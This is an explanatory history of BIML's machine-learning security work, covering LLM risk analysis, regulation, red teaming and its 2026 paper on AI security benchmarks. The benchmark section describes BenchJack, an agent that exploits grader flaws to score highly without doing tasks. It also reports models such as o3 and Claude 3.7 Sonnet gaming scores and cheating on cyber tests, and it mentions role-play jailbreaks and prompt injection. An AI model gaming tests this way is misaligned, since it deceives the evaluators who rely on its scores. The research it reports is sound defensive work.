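*The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2020) presented the top ten to readers of *Computer* in June 2020. McGraw then gave much the same talk, "Security Engineering for Machine Learning", to an IEEE audience in February 2021, at North Carolina State University a year later, and at other events in July 2022 and July 2023. The slides from 2021, 2022 and 2023 all end with the first five of the top ten. In the 2023 version, McGraw added questions for companies, such as whether their data science department "even consider[s] bad actors". The *BIML in the Barn* videos also date from this period.

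There is little public evidence that others have taken up BIML's analysis. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, includes BIML among the overviews of AI security threats in its *AI Security References*, next to NIST, Microsoft and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The listing shows that OWASP considers the work worth reading, but not that it based any of its own guidance on it. CPS-VO, a website for security researchers, carries a short summary, *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, with the same headline as the Dark Reading article. Companies may have used the BIML-78 privately, but there is no public example of a team applying it to a real system and reporting what it found.

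## Language models and the measurement of security, 2024 to 2026

BIML published its second long report, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, on 24 January 2024. The first had analysed a generic ML system and left readers to apply the analysis to real ones. McGraw, Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett reworked that analysis for LLMs. BIML presents the result as an example of how to adapt the BIML-78 and as a starting point for companies, which still have to analyse the design of their own LLM applications.

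Few companies can afford to train an LLM from scratch. Most rent or download a foundation model, a large trained model on which other developers build applications. McGraw told Fisher, in *Q&A*, that when the group adjusted its nine components for LLMs, four "just got put in a black box". The maker of the foundation model chooses the training data, divides it up and decides when training is finished. Customers inherit any risks the maker accepted in the process.

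McGraw described to Farrow three stages in which a language model learns. First, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, with nobody marking its answers right or wrong. In the second stage, fine-tuning, people show it what output they want for a given input. Finally, the maker writes instructions that steer the model's conversations without changing the network much.

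BIML counted 81 risks and placed 23 of them, or 28%, inside the black box. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), McGraw described these 23 as risk decisions that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta make on their customers' behalf. *Computer* also published an article devoted to them. McGraw dates it July 2024 in his vita but lists it as issue 4 of the monthly magazine, so it probably appeared in April.

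Training a foundation model further on a company's own material does not remove the black box risks. McGraw told TechTarget that the extra training only hides them further, and that open-source models have them too. Some open models, however, come with their training data, so a user can at least look for the problems.

McGraw's own figures show how little outsiders knew about the models and their training. He told Farrow that GPT-4 had 1.4 trillion adjustable connections and that OpenAI trained it on 1.4 trillion examples. He told Fisher that current models had 1.7 trillion connections and were trained on 14 trillion examples. OpenAI had stopped publishing these figures, and McGraw said he got his by "fishing around a lot".

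### The most important risks

BIML ranks recursive pollution, in which models learn from the published mistakes of earlier ones, first among its ten most important risks. It is a broader version of the "looping" the group described in 2020.

The process can damage a model even when the output is correct. McGraw explained this to Fisher with a bell curve, in which the thick middle represents what most people write and the thin tails represent unusual material. If 5% of the articles about a disease discuss a rare complication, a model that favours the most common continuation might mention it in only 2% of the articles it writes. A later model trained on those articles may leave it out completely. McGraw pointed out that the tails contain much of what medical experts argue about.

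He told Farrow that this was already "happening fast". The harm depends on how much of the new training data comes from models and on whether companies keep training on older human text. LLMs have become far more capable since 2024, so pollution has not caused a general decline. A gradual loss of rare knowledge would be harder to notice, because a model could lose it and still improve on average.

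Data debt is second in the top ten. Training sets are too big for anyone to check, so companies train models on errors and malicious material, and the resulting faults stay in the model until somebody deals with them. Prompt manipulation, also on the list, means wording a request so that the model does something its maker tried to prevent. McGraw's example was a chatbot that refused to play one character, agreed to play another, and then did what it had refused to do.

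The other risks that McGraw and Farrow discussed were improper use, poisoned data, data ownership and encoding integrity. Improper use includes using an LLM for work, such as medicine, that BIML thinks is unsuited to word prediction. Data ownership covers lawsuits from writers and companies whose work was used to train a model and who fear that users can extract it. Encoding integrity was already in the 2020 top ten, but it is harder to check in an LLM, which develops its own representation of the text during training.

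### Disclosure and the law

BIML argued for regulation because a company can't manage risks it can't see, and only an LLM's maker can see the 23 black box risks. McGraw said in Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* that the makers had become too big for anything except regulation to work. BIML wanted the rules to apply to the makers, and called it "folly" to control how people use LLMs without controlling how companies design them.

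Under the proposal, makers would state what data went into a model and how they fine-tuned it, much as a food label lists ingredients. A buyer could then ask why, for instance, the data included the message board 4chan. The 2024 report includes a suggestion for regulators on each of the 23 risks.

A label like this would help buyers compare models, but a list of sources does not show which documents in them are poisoned. BIML also asked that vendors explain how their models work, which they may be unable to do. McGraw told Farrow that labelling the data would not explain how a network works internally.

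European law now requires part of what BIML asked for. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. The summary has to be broad rather than technically detailed, so it falls short of the full list McGraw wanted. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with security but, as Decipher noted, contained little about LLMs or private data, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2024 California law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, starting in January 2026. These rules came out of much wider debates, and there is no sign that BIML influenced them.

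### Data feudalism

McGraw was also concerned about who controls training data, a subject he wrote about with Figueroa and Dan Geer, a security specialist and senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024) compared the early internet to a wilderness that anybody could enter. Big technology companies collected what they found there and mostly shared it with one another. After ChatGPT became popular, the owners of large data collections realised what the data was worth and began to fence it off.

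The first companies to collect the data kept their copies, while anyone who starts now faces restricted access and an internet contaminated with more output from earlier models. The three authors therefore expected early collections to become more valuable and a few companies to hold lasting power over everyone else, as feudal lords did through land. They cited an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and others that models would use up the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

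Companies do fence off their data, but the authors were less sure that this would keep competitors out, and conceded that it was "perhaps easier said than done". They pointed to smaller models trained on carefully chosen data, such as medical images checked by pathologists, and to the OLMo project, which publishes its data and tools. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) reported a White House memo alleging that groups mainly in China were copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If that is right, a company can get some of the benefit of a private data collection without seeing it. It also suggests that a model can learn something useful from another model's output, although BIML had warned mainly about the harm.

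The article lists PaLM and Chinchilla as data sets when they are language models. In it, McGraw also told Farrow, without offering evidence, that Elon Musk bought Twitter for its data.

### Whether LLMs can reason

McGraw told Farrow that LLMs do not understand, reason or think, and only predict which words are likely to come next. A few months later, McGraw and colleagues wrote that an LLM "can predict anything but knows nothing".

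In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's LLM Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language, and the contest's coordinators graded them at gold-medal level. Goldman reported that by April 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos was causing concern because it was so good at finding unknown holes in software. If we can judge reasoning by its results, McGraw was wrong about what these systems can do.

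McGraw was wrong to infer the limits of LLMs from the way they produce text. An LLM produces its answer a word at a time, but we can't tell from that what happens inside the network before each word. He said in the same interview that nobody knows how these networks do what they do, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty that there is "no possibility of thought or concepts". Little of BIML's security analysis depends on this view, because poisoned data and undisclosed decisions are a problem whether or not the model can reason.

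### The argument over red teaming

McGraw was just as blunt about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether they can make it misbehave. He was angry when the White House backed a public event at the DEF CON conference where hackers would attack AI systems. "You cannot pen test [penetration test] your way to security," he told Farrow. He had made the same objection to penetrate and patch in 1998.

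He also accused the standards agency NIST of believing that a system is secure once it survives the known attacks. That seems unfair, because the month BIML's report came out, Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy of attacks, told Dark Reading that practically all the available defences were "limited and incomplete".

Vassilev made the case for red teaming to Goldman in April 2026. He said no finite set of guardrails can stop every malicious prompt, so a company securing an AI system has to keep looking for new attacks, fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers exploit them, and be ready to recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks difficult and expensive.

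Red teaming is close to penetrate and patch, except that the defenders try to find the weaknesses before attackers do. McGraw would prefer to remove weaknesses from the design, which is surely worth trying for the maker of a model. But on his own account of the black box, customers can't inspect the training data or change the network. That leaves them few options beyond attacking the finished application and limiting what it can access. Red teaming can reveal that a system is insecure, even though it is a poor way to prove security.

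On his podcast in June 2026, McGraw discussed the limits of red teaming with Tim Schulz of Starseer, a company McGraw advises. According to BIML, they also talked about ways to observe and control a network from the inside.

### No Security Meter for AI

BIML published its next paper, *No Security Meter for AI*, on 13 May 2026, more than two years after the LLM report. It opens with the question of whether a company can find out if its AI is secure by picking a security benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and aiming for the highest score. In the summary that BIML sent to subscribers, McGraw and his co-authors say it can't.

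Their first reason is that benchmarks often fail to measure ability of any kind. Once the tasks are public, they can end up in the training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Benchmarks also tend to cover a narrow range of tasks.

The second reason is that security is a property of a whole system. A model might resist every attack in a benchmark that tests it on its own, and still become dangerous when a company connects it to email and payment accounts.

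Another problem is that many security benchmarks measure how well a model performs security tasks, such as finding holes in software, while a buyer wants to know how well the model itself withstands attack. A model could be excellent at finding software flaws and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. McGraw made this point to Goldman in April. It is the most useful point in the summary, because a buyer could easily take a high score on a "security benchmark" as a sign that the model is safe.

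BIML cited research from UC Berkeley as evidence that benchmarks fail. In that research, eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents gave near-perfect scores to systems that had completed no tasks. The summary does not name the study. That same month, a Berkeley team published similar work on ten benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark awards scores, then looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers left where a model can find them. Finally, it writes a program that gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model in a real test.

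BenchJack found 219 flaws and produced working attacks on all ten benchmarks, with near-perfect scores on nine. SWE-bench Verified, one of the ten, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its grader relies on test results from an environment the model can alter, so nine lines of code were enough to make every test appear to pass.

These results show only that a model could cheat, but there is also evidence that published scores came from cheating. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluator METR, which saw two leading models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, game the scoring in more than 30% of its runs. NIST also caught models cheating on cybersecurity tests, in some cases by looking up the solutions online and in others by crashing a server instead of breaking into it as the task intended.

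The Berkeley results only partly support BIML's stronger claim that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken". Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating attacks with fixes. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had no such tasks left within three rounds. Graders can therefore be fixed, but a better grader does nothing about leaked or narrow tasks. The repair method is awkward for McGraw because it amounts to automated red teaming followed by patches, though the Berkeley team agrees with him that designers should build security in from the start.

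### The comparison with 1998

BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998. Software security specialists then talked mostly about buffer overflows and penetration tests, while AI security specialists now talk about red teaming and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Over the following decades, software security moved to examining code and reviewing designs, and then to recording what companies do about security, as BSIMM does. BIML thinks a similar change will "probably" work for AI.

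The comparison holds for the early stage, when people focus on one famous attack and test from the outside. The next stage is less certain to follow. Reviewers of ordinary software could read its source code, but an LLM's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Tools like Starseer's may eventually help.

In the meantime BIML recommends cleaning up the "WHAT piles", its name for training data. (In McGraw's scheme, programmers who know how to do a task write down the how, and those who don't must train a machine on examples of what they want.) It also recommends managing risk through good assurance processes, the routine checks a company carries out while it builds a system.

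Cleaning the training data is good advice for a company with a modest data set of its own. It is much harder for foundation models, and McGraw, Geer and Figueroa described it in 2024 as "perhaps ultimately undoable". Customers can't do it because the model's maker holds the data.

Measuring processes has the same limitation as BSIMM, which records a company's efforts and not how secure its products are. BIML accepts this and warns that even if everything goes well "we still don't get a security meter for AI". A survey of what companies do could still be useful, since it would let them compare their practices. No such survey existed when BIML's *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 156* came out on 1 May 2026. In that episode, McGraw and Phil Venables discussed when an AI version of BSIMM might appear.

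The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted the paper's executive summary in *On AI Security* a week after publication, introducing it with only the words "Good report". He had twice been a guest on McGraw's podcast, so the praise came from an acquaintance.

### Podcast, press and talks

In 2024, McGraw presented the LLM report in a keynote at NDSS, an academic conference on network and system security. He covered the top ten risks first, then the 23 black box risks "screaming out for regulation", and finally all 81.

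The Silver Bullet podcast, which McGraw revived in March 2026, was originally a series of monthly interviews with security specialists. In the first new episode he said the original series ran from 2006 to 2018, but his vita dates the last of these episodes to December 2019. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the podcast began in April 2006 and 153 monthly episodes would end in December 2018. The vita also skips a year between episodes 147 and 148, and it lists McGraw as a Synopsys employee in the last one, though he had left the company before December 2019. By July 2026 he had released five new episodes, with Venables, Schulz, Gadi Evron of Knostic AI, Giovanni Vigna of UC Santa Barbara and Artem Dinaberg of the security firm Trail of Bits as guests.

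McGraw lists 14 press appearances for 2024, including BIML's own press release, but only one for 2025, when he also published no BIML report or article. By July 2026 he had nine for the year, including appearances in the *New York Times* and on the German broadcaster DW, and two in *Fortune*.

The first of the *Fortune* pieces, by Goldman, described a meeting near Washington in April at which BIML, NIST, OWASP and other bodies that write security guidance tried to make their overlapping advice more consistent. Mythos was in the news that week, and Rob van der Veer of OWASP's AI Exchange, who led the session, warned that such systems were shifting the balance toward attackers. McGraw was calmer, recalling that banks had once been shocked to discover they were software companies, and said the industry could apply what it had learned then to machine learning.

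Purdue University's security seminar scheduled an online talk by McGraw on *No Security Meter for AI* for 11 November 2026.
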